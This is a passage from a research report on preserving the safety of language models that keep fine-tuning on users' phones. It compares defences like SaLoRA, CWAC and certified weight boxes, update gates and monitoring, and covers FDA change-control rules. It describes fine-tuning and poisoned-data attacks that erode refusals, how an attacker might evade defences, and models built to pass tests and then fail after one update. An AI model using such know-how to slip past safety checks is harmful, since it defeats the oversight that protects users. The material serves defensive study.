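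In tests of Safe LoRA, an attack counted as successful if the model's answer contained no refusal phrase. After Llama 2 7B trained on the harmless Alpaca dataset, 86.7 per cent of attacks succeeded with ordinary LoRA and 6.7 per cent with Safe LoRA. The researchers also trained the model to summarize conversations, with 100 harmful examples mixed into 1,000 ordinary ones. Safe LoRA reduced successful attacks from 45.5 to 8.8 per cent by projecting only about 11 per cent of the adapted layers, and the summaries were nearly as good.

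When all the training examples were harmful, projecting every layer returned the model's safety and general ability almost exactly to their original levels. This suggests that the projection removed nearly everything the adapter had learned. Removing that much is good when the training is harmful, but it would make a personal adapter useless.

The right threshold also varies by model, and *SafeMERGE* (2025) had to tune it between 0.1 and 1. *CSULoRA* (2026) avoids an all-or-nothing choice by keeping the part of an update that agrees with the safety training and gradually weakening the rest.

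Applying the projection on a phone would take little computation, but C is as large as the layer it protects. The 72 matrices for the example adapter take 604 MB at 16 bits, though the phone could keep them in a file and load one at a time. A developer that has never published its unaligned model should ship C instead of V, because anyone could subtract V from the aligned weights to recover the unaligned ones.

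### SaLoRA: blocking changes to refusals during training

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, restrict the adapter from the start of training and don't need an unaligned model. They run about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the original model and record each layer's outputs. From these they find the 32 directions in which the outputs are strongest, and store them as the columns of a matrix U. They then add a fixed module to the adapter, so that the layer's update is

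(I − UUᵀ)BA

SaLoRA's module removes any part of the adapter's output that lies along those 32 directions. If (0.6, 0.8) were one of them, an output of (0.5, −0.2) would become (0.416, −0.312), which has no component in that direction. The module would block an output of (−0.3, −0.4) entirely, because it lies along the same line. Safe LoRA does the opposite, keeping the part of an update that lies along its chosen directions.

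The researchers trained several models for one pass over Alpaca and used Llama Guard 3 to judge their answers to other harmful prompts from the same collection. The table gives the percentage of answers judged harmful for models trained with rank-16 adapters.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.4 | 47.8 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 23.7 | 11.7 | 82.5 |
| Safe LoRA | 15.7 | 8.5 | 63.0 |
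| SaLoRA | 3.5 | 2.9 | 31.7 |

SaLoRA kept the Llama models close to their original safety, and accuracy on eight commonsense tests was at least as good as with ordinary LoRA. But the prompts that defined the protected directions came from the same collection as the test prompts, so SaLoRA may preserve safety less well for other kinds of harm.

Li, Si and colleagues think ordinary LoRA damages safety by changing how the model represents harmful prompts. A simple classifier that recognized these prompts from the original model's activations became more than 10 percentage points less accurate after the model was fine-tuned. The representations had therefore changed, but the model may still be able to recognize harm, as Guo and colleagues concluded from their own tests.

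SaLoRA is among the less demanding methods for a phone. The developer can calculate U in advance, and storing it takes 9.4 MB for the example adapter. The finished adapter takes twice the usual space because the phone must also keep its starting values. On a server, preparation took 0.12 hours and training took 2.98 hours, compared with 2.95 hours to train ordinary LoRA. The phone would have to do part of the preparation itself, because choosing good starting values requires the new training data. Without this step, SaLoRA learned its task less well than ordinary LoRA.

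### Constraining weights and activations together

A layer's output depends on its weights and on the activations it receives. For example, if a weight of 2 multiplies an activation of 3, the output is 6. If the activation rises to 4, the output becomes 8, even though the weight stays the same. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that protecting refusals therefore requires limits on both weights and activations.

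To limit the weight changes, coupled weight and activation constraints (CWAC) records the inputs that certain layers receive while the original model refuses harmful prompts. It then allows weight changes only in directions where these inputs have almost no component. If X contains the recorded inputs, the projection Π onto those directions satisfies ΠX ≈ 0, so the permitted change ΔWΠ barely alters a layer's outputs for those inputs.

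To limit the activations, the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They pick 100 features linked to refusals. At each training step, the model also processes some harmful prompts, and the software penalizes it for changing these features:

total loss = task loss + λ · (average squared change in the features)

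The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on three harmless tasks. After ordinary training, the model gave harmful answers to an average of 66 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 9.8 per cent after training with CWAC. Task accuracy was about the same with both methods.

Their tests don't fully support the claim that both constraints are necessary. With Llama 3, the weight constraint alone gave 17.1 per cent harmful answers, compared with 10.9 per cent for both constraints in the same test. With Mistral 7B, the weight constraint alone gave fewer harmful answers than both together (19.3 against 23.8 per cent), but task accuracy was lower. Constraining the activations matters partly because the weight constraint covers only one matrix in each protected layer, so changes to the other weights can still alter that matrix's input.

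CWAC would be hard to run on a phone. Training the autoencoder took 6.5 hours on a server GPU, and building the projections took another 18 minutes, but the developer could do both once. Memory is a larger problem, because a layer whose wide stage has 11,000 values needs a projection matrix with 121 million entries, which takes 242 MB. The phone would also need to store harmful prompts and process them during every update. The researchers fully fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which took 46 GB of memory, and did not test CWAC with adapters.

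### Choosing which examples to learn from

Bach and colleagues' finding that examples with large gradients do the most damage suggests a simple precaution, which is to leave those examples out. Bach and colleagues do this separately for each batch:

1. Calculate the loss on every example and discard those more than one standard deviation from the average. About two thirds remain.
2. Calculate the size of each remaining example's gradient.
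3. Find the median size, and train on the examples closest to it. By default, these make up a fifth of the original batch.

With a batch of 32, the software calculates about 22 gradients and trains on six examples. It needs no safety data and doesn't check whether an example's content is harmful.

The researchers trained adapters on four harmless datasets in sequence: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the tests run after each dataset.

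| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7 | 44.2 |
| A random fifth | 31.1 | 31.9 |
| All examples, with elastic weight consolidation | 17.4 | 40.2 |
| A fifth with medium-sized gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 |

Elastic weight consolidation helped Qwen more than Llama, probably because its usual form protects weights that matter for earlier tasks, which may not be the ones that matter for refusals. Capping gradient size reduced Qwen's rate only to 31.2 per cent. This suggests that much of the harm is caused by the direction of these examples' gradients, which a cap doesn't change.

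The rates behind these averages varied widely between stages. For Llama, the standard deviation was about 17 percentage points, nearly as large as the average. The rates also depended on the order of the datasets. In two other orders, selection brought Llama's rate down to about 1 per cent, but the other methods' rates were also much lower than in the original order.

Selecting the smallest gradients instead was even safer, at 13.3 per cent for Llama, but reduced task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points across the models.

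This trade could make a phone worse at learning its owner's style. In an audit of 10,000 examples, those with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, while those with medium gradients averaged 55. The software might therefore discard the owner's short texts, which may best show how she writes. If she had written 405 reviews, the phone would also train on only about 81 of them in each pass.

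Selection made training take 1.5 times as long on a server, partly because the software had to calculate each example's gradient separately. A phone that processes one message at a time already does this, so the extra time might be smaller. However, the phone would need to compare a group of messages before updating the adapter. It could store their gradients, which would take about 100 MB for 22 gradients with the example adapter, or recalculate the ones it selects.

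### Proving a bound on every possible update

The methods so far make damage less likely, but none guarantees how the updated model will behave. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, instead look for a region of weight settings where every model meets a chosen requirement. In practice, the region is a box that gives each weight a lower and upper limit.

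1. The developer chooses a measurable property and a threshold, such as an error rate of at most 5 per cent on an earlier task.
2. The software calculates the worst result that any weights in the box could give on a set of test examples.
3. It enlarges the box as far as it can while this worst case stays within the threshold.
4. After any later training, it moves each weight that has left the box back to the nearest limit.

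Suppose a tiny model refuses a request when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, and a harmful request has the input (2, 1). If the box allows w₁ from 0.8 to 1.2 and w₂ from −0.1 to 0.3, the lowest possible score is

0.8 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.5

Every model in the box therefore refuses the request. If training moves the weights to (−0.5, 0.4), the score is −0.6 and the model complies. Moving the weights back to the nearest limits of the box gives (0.8, 0.3), where the score is 1.9 and the model refuses again. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update, even if someone chose the data to cause harm.

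The calculation is exact only for the test examples, so the researchers add a margin for other examples of the same kind. With N fresh, randomly drawn examples and a permitted chance β that the guarantee is wrong, the margin for an error rate is

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

For 1,000 examples and β = 0.05, this margin is 3.9 percentage points. If the worst-case error on those examples is 5 per cent, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 8.9 per cent for every model in the box. The guarantee applies only to requests drawn from the same distribution as the examples, so it does not cover a new type of harmful request or a language missing from the test set.

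The certificate also covers only the property that the developer wrote down. A guarantee that the model refuses dangerous chemistry questions doesn't stop it from becoming more flattering, and a model that refused everything would satisfy the guarantee. Even "refuses" is hard to define precisely, because a model might begin with an apology and then give the dangerous instructions. Developers can add requirements, but each one tends to make the box smaller.

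A box can leave the weights so little room to move that the model learns almost nothing. In one test with handwritten digits, a model limited to an ordinary box reached only 20 per cent accuracy on a new task. Accuracy rose to 73 per cent when the researchers used examples of the new task to decide which weights needed more room. A developer could use typical messages to make this choice, but wouldn't know what each owner will write.

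The method is still far from protecting a phone assistant. The researchers tested it on small image models and on single layers that classify hate speech or sentiment using a frozen language model's representations of text. In a deep network, the worst-case estimate gets looser with every layer, and the limits may become so tight that the early layers effectively freeze. If a useful box did exist for the example adapter, the developer would do the hard calculation, and the phone would need only 9.4 MB to store the limits and very little time to apply them.

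### In-cell learning: a new model from the same file

Quantization suggests another set of limits. In the earlier example of 4-bit storage, code 8 stood for 0.10 and neighbouring codes were 0.05 apart, so every weight from 0.075 to 0.125 rounds to code 8. *In-Cell Learning* calls this range the weight's cell and lets training move the weight only within it. The updated weight is

w = ŵ + M · tanh(s · u)

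Here ŵ is the stored value, u comes from a trained low-rank matrix, s is a fixed scale, and M is slightly less than the distance to the edge of the cell. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the weight can't leave its cell. The changes go into a separate file, and removing them restores the original model exactly.

The paper proves that training can't move a weight out of its cell as long as the codes and scales stay fixed and the numbers are stored precisely enough. It checks this by rounding the updated weights and comparing them with the released codes, for up to 24 billion weights in one model. They matched except in two long runs, where one weight out of 1.4 billion differed each time, after six updates had pushed weights close to the edges of their cells.

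Published 4-bit versions of Qwen3 and Gemma learned 83 to 99 per cent of a set of real facts this way. But the models learned less from later updates, and accuracy on one commonsense test fell by 13.7 percentage points over a sequence of six updates. Re-quantizing the model makes room for more updates but changes the released file.

The paper doesn't establish whether a model that has learned about a new programming library can write working programs with it. It also doesn't claim that tests of the released model apply to the updated one. The method isn't specific to facts, so the same small changes could in principle alter the model's behaviour, including its refusals.

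A model's behaviour can therefore change even when its file doesn't. In one test, the researchers took an update whose training had gone badly wrong and moved every weight back into its cell. The file still matched the original exactly, but the model could no longer predict text. Its perplexity on a standard test was 2.1 million, compared with about 29 for the released model. A regulator or app that checked only the file would not have detected the change.

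An ordinary adapter also leaves the base model's file unchanged if the phone stores it separately, and deleting it restores the original behaviour. In-cell learning adds a limit on how far each weight can move. The researchers measured the model with and without this limit in 16 runs where training had converged. In all 16, confining the update to the cells reduced the damage to the model's predictions on unrelated text. When training had already gone badly wrong, confining the update made the damage worse. On a phone, the tanh also prevents the usual shortcut of multiplying by the adapter's two thin matrices separately. The phone would have to rebuild each full-sized matrix as it ran the model, or store a second, larger copy of the weights.

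### Accidents, hostile data and owners who remove the limits

SaLoRA and sample selection are the most practical of these methods for an owner who only wants better drafts. Both work with adapters, and both reduced accidental damage to safe behaviour in tests with harmless data. A developer could combine them, but would have to test whether the adapter still learned anything useful from short messages.

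Hostile data, such as emails an attacker writes for a phone to learn from, is a harder test. Peng, Zhang and colleagues tested something similar by mixing harmful examples into a dataset of film reviews and fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on it. One method they compared adds a few examples of safe answers to the training data. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

| Training | No harmful data | 5% harmful | 10% harmful | 50% harmful |
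|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.9 | 72.7 | 78.9 | 82.0 |
| With added safety examples | 23.6 | 26.8 | 48.4 | 62.2 |
| CWAC | 9.9 | 10.5 | 20.0 | 30.8 |

CWAC worked well when 5 per cent of the data was harmful, but it allowed about twice as many harmful answers at 10 per cent. The attackers in this test also didn't adapt to the defence. Hsu and colleagues warn that someone who knows how Safe LoRA works may find a way around it. Sample selection has a similar weakness, since an attacker could write harmful examples that produce medium-sized gradients.

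Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, compared attacks and defences under the same conditions and found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks from another. How well a defence worked also depended on the model's architecture and existing safety training. They count refusing too many harmless requests as safety drift too. A harmfulness score can't detect this, because a model that became more cautious about everything would appear safer.

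None of these methods can stop an owner who controls the training software, because she can remove the projection, skip the selection step or train an ordinary adapter instead. On a locked phone, the operating system could refuse to load an update that breaks the rules. It could examine the finished adapter to check whether its weights lie inside a certified box or whether its output avoids SaLoRA's protected directions. The finished adapter doesn't show whether sample selection was used, so the system would have to supervise the training itself.

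## How can anyone check a model that keeps changing in the field?

Limits on training make a harmful update less likely, but someone still has to check the updated model. The developer ran its safety tests on the weights it released. Once a phone has changed those weights, the test results are only indirect evidence about the model on that phone.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Before release, testers confirm that it refuses to write malware. Over the next six months, users sometimes object to a refusal, usually for a legitimate reason, and the assistant gradually learns to refuse less. The test report no longer describes its behavior, even though nobody attacked it. Safety measures currently benefit from being applied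 after everything else that shapes the model. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this a last-mover advantage, which disappears when the model keeps learning.

More testing before release can't fully solve the problem, because two models can give identical answers and still change differently under the same training. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input x by two weights, so its output is abx. One version has a = 1 and b = 1, and another has a = 100 and b = 0.01, so both output x. Suppose each version is then trained for one step on an input of 1, with a step size of 0.01 and an output gradient of 1. Each weight's gradient equals the other weight.

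- In the first version, both weights fall to 0.99, and the output falls from 1 to 0.98.
- In the second, a hardly changes, but b falls to −0.99, and the output falls from 1 to −99.

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) uses a matrix version of this trick to prove that testing a model's answers can't guarantee how it will behave after an update. The researchers also built language models that passed standard tests of privacy, honesty and resistance to harmful requests, then failed badly after one training step on harmless data. They deliberately designed the models to fail this way and don't claim that ordinary training produces such models.

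Even in the cloud, it is hard to match a safety test to the model in use. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed public documents from 13 companies that develop or host models. None gave outsiders enough information to link a published safety test to the version answering users' requests. Those companies can look up which version they are running, but the developer of a phone model that trains overnight may not know what model any of the phones now has.

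### Are tests before release losing force?

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, make a broader argument in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. Developers and regulators mostly assess models before release, on the assumption that a model's abilities depend on the computing power and data that went into training it. The paper argues that this approach becomes less effective as more of a system's ability comes from other sources:

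- More computation for each answer. With one such technique, a 4-billion-parameter model performed as well as some larger reasoning models.
- Tools, other software around the model, or fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and found a previously unknown security flaw.
- Restricted assets, such as classified data that the developer's testers never had.

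A developer can't test every combination that other people will build. Goemans and colleagues discuss continual learning only briefly, as a problem that may grow. A safe model could drift into unsafe behaviour because a malicious user feeds it bad data, or because it accidentally unlearns its safety training. The researchers suggest monitoring models after release, but add that much depends on how developers implement continual learning.

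Their monitoring proposals don't suit phones very well. Developers would watch public leaderboards, code-sharing sites and social media for new techniques, and share information about threats with other companies. This might uncover a popular method for removing refusals, but it wouldn't show that one owner's adapter had made the model stop refusing. They also propose monitoring cloud computers, but that can't cover a model that runs offline.

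Goemans and colleagues also discuss the objection that the base model still limits what anyone can achieve with it, since the most impressive demonstrations used the best models available. They agree that testing models before release remains important, but reply that as ordinary models improve, more people can reach dangerous abilities, even if the best models stay ahead.

The objection is fairly strong when it comes to personal models gaining new abilities. Training on a few hundred product reviews is unlikely to teach a 3-billion-parameter model to find security flaws. But a model can stop refusing harmful requests without gaining any new ability, so a developer still needs a way to check the updated version.

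### A test for every update

An update gate is a test that a field update must pass before the device starts using it. On a phone, it could work as follows:

1. The phone trains a new adapter, the candidate, in a separate file and keeps using the current one.
2. It runs the candidate on fixed safety and ability tests from the developer. The phone never trains on these tests, since the model might then learn to pass them without becoming safer.
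3. It runs the last accepted version on the same tests and compares the results.
4. It adopts the candidate if the results are good enough and deletes it if they are clearly worse. If they are unclear, it keeps the current version and tests again with new prompts.
5. It keeps earlier adapters so that it can go back. At 4.7 MB each, a year of weekly adapters takes 244 MB.
6. It records the versions of the base model, adapter and tests, along with the results and the decision.

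Google tested the training and comparison steps with its keyboard. *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (Wang, Mathews and colleagues, 2019) describes how each phone trained a small next-word model on the older 80 per cent of its owner's stored typing. The phone tested the model on the newest 20 per cent before and after training, and sent Google only the change in the results.

More than 500,000 phones took part. Average accuracy rose from 16.6 to 19 per cent with the best settings, but fell by 1.9 percentage points with one other combination. Small batches with a high learning rate made the model worse for many users. The researchers therefore proposed that a phone should adopt a personal model only if it passes such a test, but they did not put the personal models into live use.

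The keyboard test was easy to automate because the correct answer was whatever the owner typed next. Testing refusals on the phone requires an automatic judge to decide whether a reply to a harmful request is acceptable, and these judges can wrongly label nonsensical replies as harmful.

The gate itself also needs checking. *BRIDGE* (2026) does this by counting how many accepted updates failed to improve results on reference data that the gate never uses for its decisions. A developer could do the same with volunteers' phones before relying on a gate for everyone else.

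### How many prompts are enough?

If a model fails a proportion p of all the prompts it might receive, its chance of passing n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the upper 95 per cent limit on the failure rate of a model with a perfect score:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, describes it as very accurate for large n. The table assumes the phone needs ten seconds to answer and judge each prompt.

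| Prompts passed without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Time on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 5 minutes |
| 300 | About 1% | 50 minutes |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 3.5 days |

Showing a failure rate below 0.1 per cent would therefore take over four times as long as the plugged-in training run on 405 reviews. If the model failed once, the phone would have to run about 4,700 prompts to support the same claim. The prompts must also be independent, so 100 rewordings of each of 30 requests don't count as 3,000 tests.

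A safety test that requires a perfect score could fail even the base model. In the Canadian study of fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 5.1 per cent of harmful prompts before any further training. At that rate, it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering 300 such prompts without a harmful answer. A practical test therefore has to check whether an update made the model worse.

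Even a fairly accurate gate makes many mistakes when ten million phones use it every week. If it wrongly rejects 1 per cent of good updates, it could stop 100,000 a week. Over a year, each phone would have a 41 per cent chance of losing at least one good update. The owner would usually keep last week's model, so these mistakes do little harm. Wrong acceptances are more serious. If 1 per cent of updates were harmful and the gate caught 95 per cent of those, 5,000 harmful updates would still get through every week.

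### Checking only where two versions differ

Comparing two versions of a model can require far fewer human judgements than testing each separately. If both give the same answer to an input, the update has not changed accuracy on that input, whatever the correct answer is. Suppose the old and new versions of an email sorter disagree on 20 of 1,000 emails. Accuracy on the 1,000 can't have fallen by more than 2 percentage points, and someone needs to check only the 20 to find out how much it changed.

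*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) turned this idea into a gate that remains statistically valid even if the operator checks the results repeatedly and stops once they are clear enough. In tests, it approved 56 per cent of harmless updates without anyone labelling a correct answer. When it did need labels, it used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when people labelled a random sample of all inputs.

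The tests included fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but only on classification tasks. The guarantee doesn't cover open-ended chat, where two different replies may be equally good, so it would be better suited to sorting email on a phone than to drafting messages. The phone would also have to run both versions on the same inputs, which uses more battery.

### A gate that accepts nothing

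Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, studied gates for embodied agents, AI systems that act through a body such as a robot's. In their simulation, an agent learned to push objects a chosen distance. The ten tasks differed in how far an object moved for a given push. The agent started with two tasks and met the other eight one at a time, with an opportunity to update after each. The researchers ran the simulation 32 times, for a total of 256 update opportunities.

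At each opportunity to update, the software produced four candidate updates and chose one to test. To pass, the candidate needed a success rate on the new task at least 5 percentage points higher than the current version's. On each old task, its success rate could be no more than 5 points below that of a stored reference version. The test ran both versions from the same random starting conditions, within a fixed budget of trial runs.

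Afterwards, the researchers tested every candidate on 4,096 starting conditions per task to determine which updates should have passed. At least one candidate should have passed in 233 of the 256 rounds. The researchers compared three gates that differed only in their statistical method. The table shows how many updates each gate accepted.

| Gate | 200 trial runs per round | 2,000 trial runs | 20,000 trial runs |
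|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the range of possible results | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Based on how much the results varied | 0 | 0 | 195 |
| Based on disagreements between the two versions | 0 | 81 | 229 |

None of the gates accepted an update that broke the rules, but the range-based gate achieved this by never letting the agent learn.

Its method allows for the widest possible variation in results, so each of its three comparisons needed 4,229 pairs of runs, or 25,374 runs in total, even if the old and new versions behaved identically every time. The disagreement-based gate counts how often one version succeeds where the other fails. If they never disagree on an old task, 117 pairs are enough to show that the new version has kept the skill.

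Ma and Wu therefore argue that researchers should also report missed opportunities, meaning the share of rounds with an acceptable update in which the system didn't adopt one. They measured this in a second experiment, where each decision affected what the agent learned next. The gates had 2,000 trial runs per round.

| Method | Updates adopted | Opportunities missed | Final success | Success lost on old tasks |
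|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 100% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Train on the new task, no gate | 100% | 99.4% | 28.1% | 79.9 points |
| Range-based gate | 0% | 100% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Disagreement-based gate | 37.1% | 60.4% | 59.6% | 0 points |
| Replay, no gate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 points |

The best gate nearly doubled the agent's final success, but replay without a gate did much better. Preventing forgetting during training was more useful here than filtering updates afterwards. But the agent could store all its earlier demonstrations, whereas a phone doesn't have the developer's safety training data. The simulation was also very simple, with one action per attempt, and one candidate update in each round left the old skills unchanged by design. Ma and Wu did not test a physical robot or a language model.

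The value of a gate also depends on how often updates do harm. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) studied software that detects network intrusions. When the system deployed every update, 39 per cent were harmful. None of the 506 updates that passed the gates and could be evaluated was harmful, but many of these cases were related, so the rule of three doesn't apply. The harm appeared only under controlled conditions. On 13 streams of data in their original time order, deploying every update never did worse than keeping the first model.

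The system's protection also failed when attacks made up only 1 per cent of the traffic, because two thirds of its 32-item samples contained no attack. A phone that tested updates only on its owner's ordinary messages would have the same problem, since few of those messages would be harmful requests.

### How small losses add up

Suppose a gate allows a drop of half a percentage point because smaller drops are hard to detect. If it compares each weekly update only with the previous version, the model could lose 26 points in a year and still pass every test.

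*OmniPilot* (2026), a tool that predicts how fast language models will run on different graphics processors, has a gate that can pass a new version with a slightly higher error. In the one update cycle it reports, the average prediction error rose from 5.89 to 6.19 per cent, and the new version passed. The data had also changed slightly, so the new version was not necessarily worse, but ten such increases would bring the error to 8.89 per cent.

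Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this gradual decline bio-creep, a term from drug research. They simulated a diagnostic program scored on sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). The gate allowed either score to fall by up to 5 points if the other improved. Each proposed update lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which score fell. Every two updates therefore lowered both scores by a net 1.25 points, which would add up to 12.5 points after 20 updates.

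A gate that compared each update only with the last accepted version let both scores decline substantially, while gates that compared each update with every version accepted so far limited the decline.

Comparing updates only with the original version has a different weakness, because it can miss the loss of skills learned since. In Ma and Wu's example, a skill's success rate rises from 30 to 90 per cent, then falls to 26. The last version passes because it is within 5 points of the original, although the model has lost everything it learned. Their own gate replaces the reference version only when tests show that the new one is at least as good. A phone could check refusals against the base model and learned skills against the best version confirmed so far.

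The risk of a wrong decision also builds up with repeated testing. *SGM* (2025) spreads a single error budget over a whole series of updates. Ma and Wu do this by giving test number t an allowance of

α_t = 6δ / (π²t²)

where δ is the permitted chance of ever accepting an update that breaks the rules. With δ at 5 per cent, the first test gets about 3 per cent and the 52nd about 0.001 per cent. However many tests there are, the allowances never add up to more than δ. But later tests need more evidence. In the example with three comparisons, the number of pairs needed to confirm an unchanged skill rises from 117 in the first week to 271 after a year.

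Updating less often uses up the budget more slowly. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) describes how to schedule updates under a limit on the expected number of unsafe ones. Waiting lets more data build up, which makes a bad update less likely. The paper finds that cutting the permitted risk by a given factor adds a fixed amount to the waiting time instead of multiplying it, so a stricter safety limit doesn't have to stop a model from learning.

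### Simulating months of use before release

The developer can't examine each personal model because there are too many. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues propose testing how a model changes over time. Before release, a developer would run many copies with simulated users, some ordinary and some hostile. At regular intervals, it would pause learning, test each copy's abilities and safety, then resume learning. The results could also train a monitor to predict problems in deployed models. If the monitor predicted one, a circuit-breaker would pause learning or restore an earlier version.

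Simulations would be cheap compared with updating every phone from a server. The earlier estimate for training on 405 reviews was 6 cents per run. At that price, a year of weekly updates for 3,000 simulated owners would cost about $10,000, plus the cost of testing. If none of the 3,000 models became unsafe, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the share of real owners' models that become unsafe at about 0.1 per cent. Among ten million phones, that could still be 10,000 unsafe models. This limit assumes that the simulated owners behave like real ones.

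Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways simulations could mislead. Learning may be chaotic, so that a tiny difference in a model's early experience leads to very different behaviour months later. A model may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the simulations may never reach the harmful ones. The paper has no experiments showing how common either problem is, and recommends looking for both problems in today's systems.

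### Watching ten million phones

Problems that simulations miss may show up only after release. Developers can look for them across many devices in several ways, which differ in what they reveal about device owners and how much choice owners have.

| Method | What it reveals | Privacy cost | Can the owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Faults in new training software before most phones have it | Low if phones send only summaries | Yes, if the system lets her delay or skip the update |
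| Private aggregate statistics | How results change across all phones | Low, but depends on the measurements and the protection | Yes, since the totals don't need every phone |
| Signed records of updates | When a model changed and which tests it passed | Moderate, since they can show when and how she uses the device | She can keep them on the phone unless a service demands them |
| Proof from the hardware | Which approved software is running | Low to moderate, since the proof may identify the device | Yes, but a service may then refuse to work |
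| Remote rollback | Nothing by itself; it restores an earlier version | Low | On a locked phone, perhaps only by staying offline |

Personal adapters can't go through a staged release in the usual way because each one exists on only one phone, but a developer can stage the release of the software that trains them. If 10,000 phones get the new software first and a fault ruins one model in 1,000, about ten of those phones will have a bad model, so the developer has a chance to notice the fault before everyone gets the software. Apple has used something close to this for personalized news and speech recognition. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021) describes how Apple's system tests candidate models on users' devices and finds the most promising ones before any users see the results in a live trial.

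When Google tested a keyboard that adapts to where each person taps, it collected aggregate statistics such as typing speed and the share of words modified (*Spatial model personalization in Gboard*, 2022). These would show that a keyboard had become hard to use, but not that an assistant had started giving dangerous advice.

Phones could also share the safety testing. If 1,000 phones each ran 30 prompts, the developer would get 30,000 results for five minutes' work per phone, and secure aggregation could hide each phone's results. But an average can hide a few very bad models. If the model on one phone in 1,000 no longer refused anything, the average failure rate would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points. A histogram like those Wang, Mathews and colleagues collected could show such phones as a separate group, though the noise that differential privacy adds might hide a very small group.

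When something goes wrong, signed records help investigators find out what happened. The phone could store the test results for each adapter with a hash of the adapter, a short code that changes if the file does. Balachandran's gate produces a record of this kind, with the permitted loss, the confidence level, the verdict and the number of labels used. OmniPilot keeps a log that lets its users trace every recommendation to a particular version of its model. A signature shows that nobody has altered a record since the phone signed it. But if someone had already tampered with the test software, the phone would sign a false result.

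Hardware can help with that problem. In remote attestation, a protected part of the device measures the installed software and signs the result, and a verifier compares it with a known approved value. But a personal adapter has no approved value, because nobody else has seen it. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) checks hidden marks in randomly chosen layers of a language model. It was built to protect manufacturers from resellers who install other models, so it treats an added LoRA adapter as tampering and blocks the model, even if the phone trained the adapter itself.

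The hardware could instead check the parts that should stay the same: the base model, the training program and the gate. Attestation shows only which software is installed, so the verifier would also need proof that the gate had run on the new adapter. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a related proof on a microcontroller. The device proves that a result came from the intended model and a genuine sensor reading, without revealing the reading. This added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07 per cent, to the running time. A similar proof could show that an adapter had passed its tests without revealing the adapter or the owner's messages, but it could not show whether the tests were any good.

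Remote rollback is the only one of these methods that repairs a model. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes rollback among the basic safeguards for AI agents, along with logs that leave out personal information. If the developer discovers a fault after six weeks, each phone must restore an adapter saved before the fault or return to the base model. The phone must also set aside the examples that caused the fault, or the next night's training may reintroduce it. Rollback also creates a new risk, because an attacker who took over the rollback system could return every phone to a version with a known weakness.

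## What do regulators require of a product that learns after approval?

Developers of ordinary phone software mostly have no legal duty to test field updates, keep records of them or make them reversible. Regulators have written the most detailed rules for medical devices, where a change to a model can affect a diagnosis or treatment. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell such a device and to make any later change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that this system assumes devices will stay largely the same once in use, whereas AI devices are expected to change.

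### Predetermined change control plans

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer seek permission for certain future changes to a device when it applies to sell the device. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The guidance isn't binding, and FDA staff stressed in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that the plans are optional.

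A plan has three parts. The details below are from the FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance, which has the same structure.

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It fixes the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. If an update fails for reasons that the manufacturer can't resolve, it must record the failure and not release the update.
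3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and what they add up to.

Every change must keep the device within its intended use. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer must follow it. Selling a device that departs from the plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can have such devices seized.

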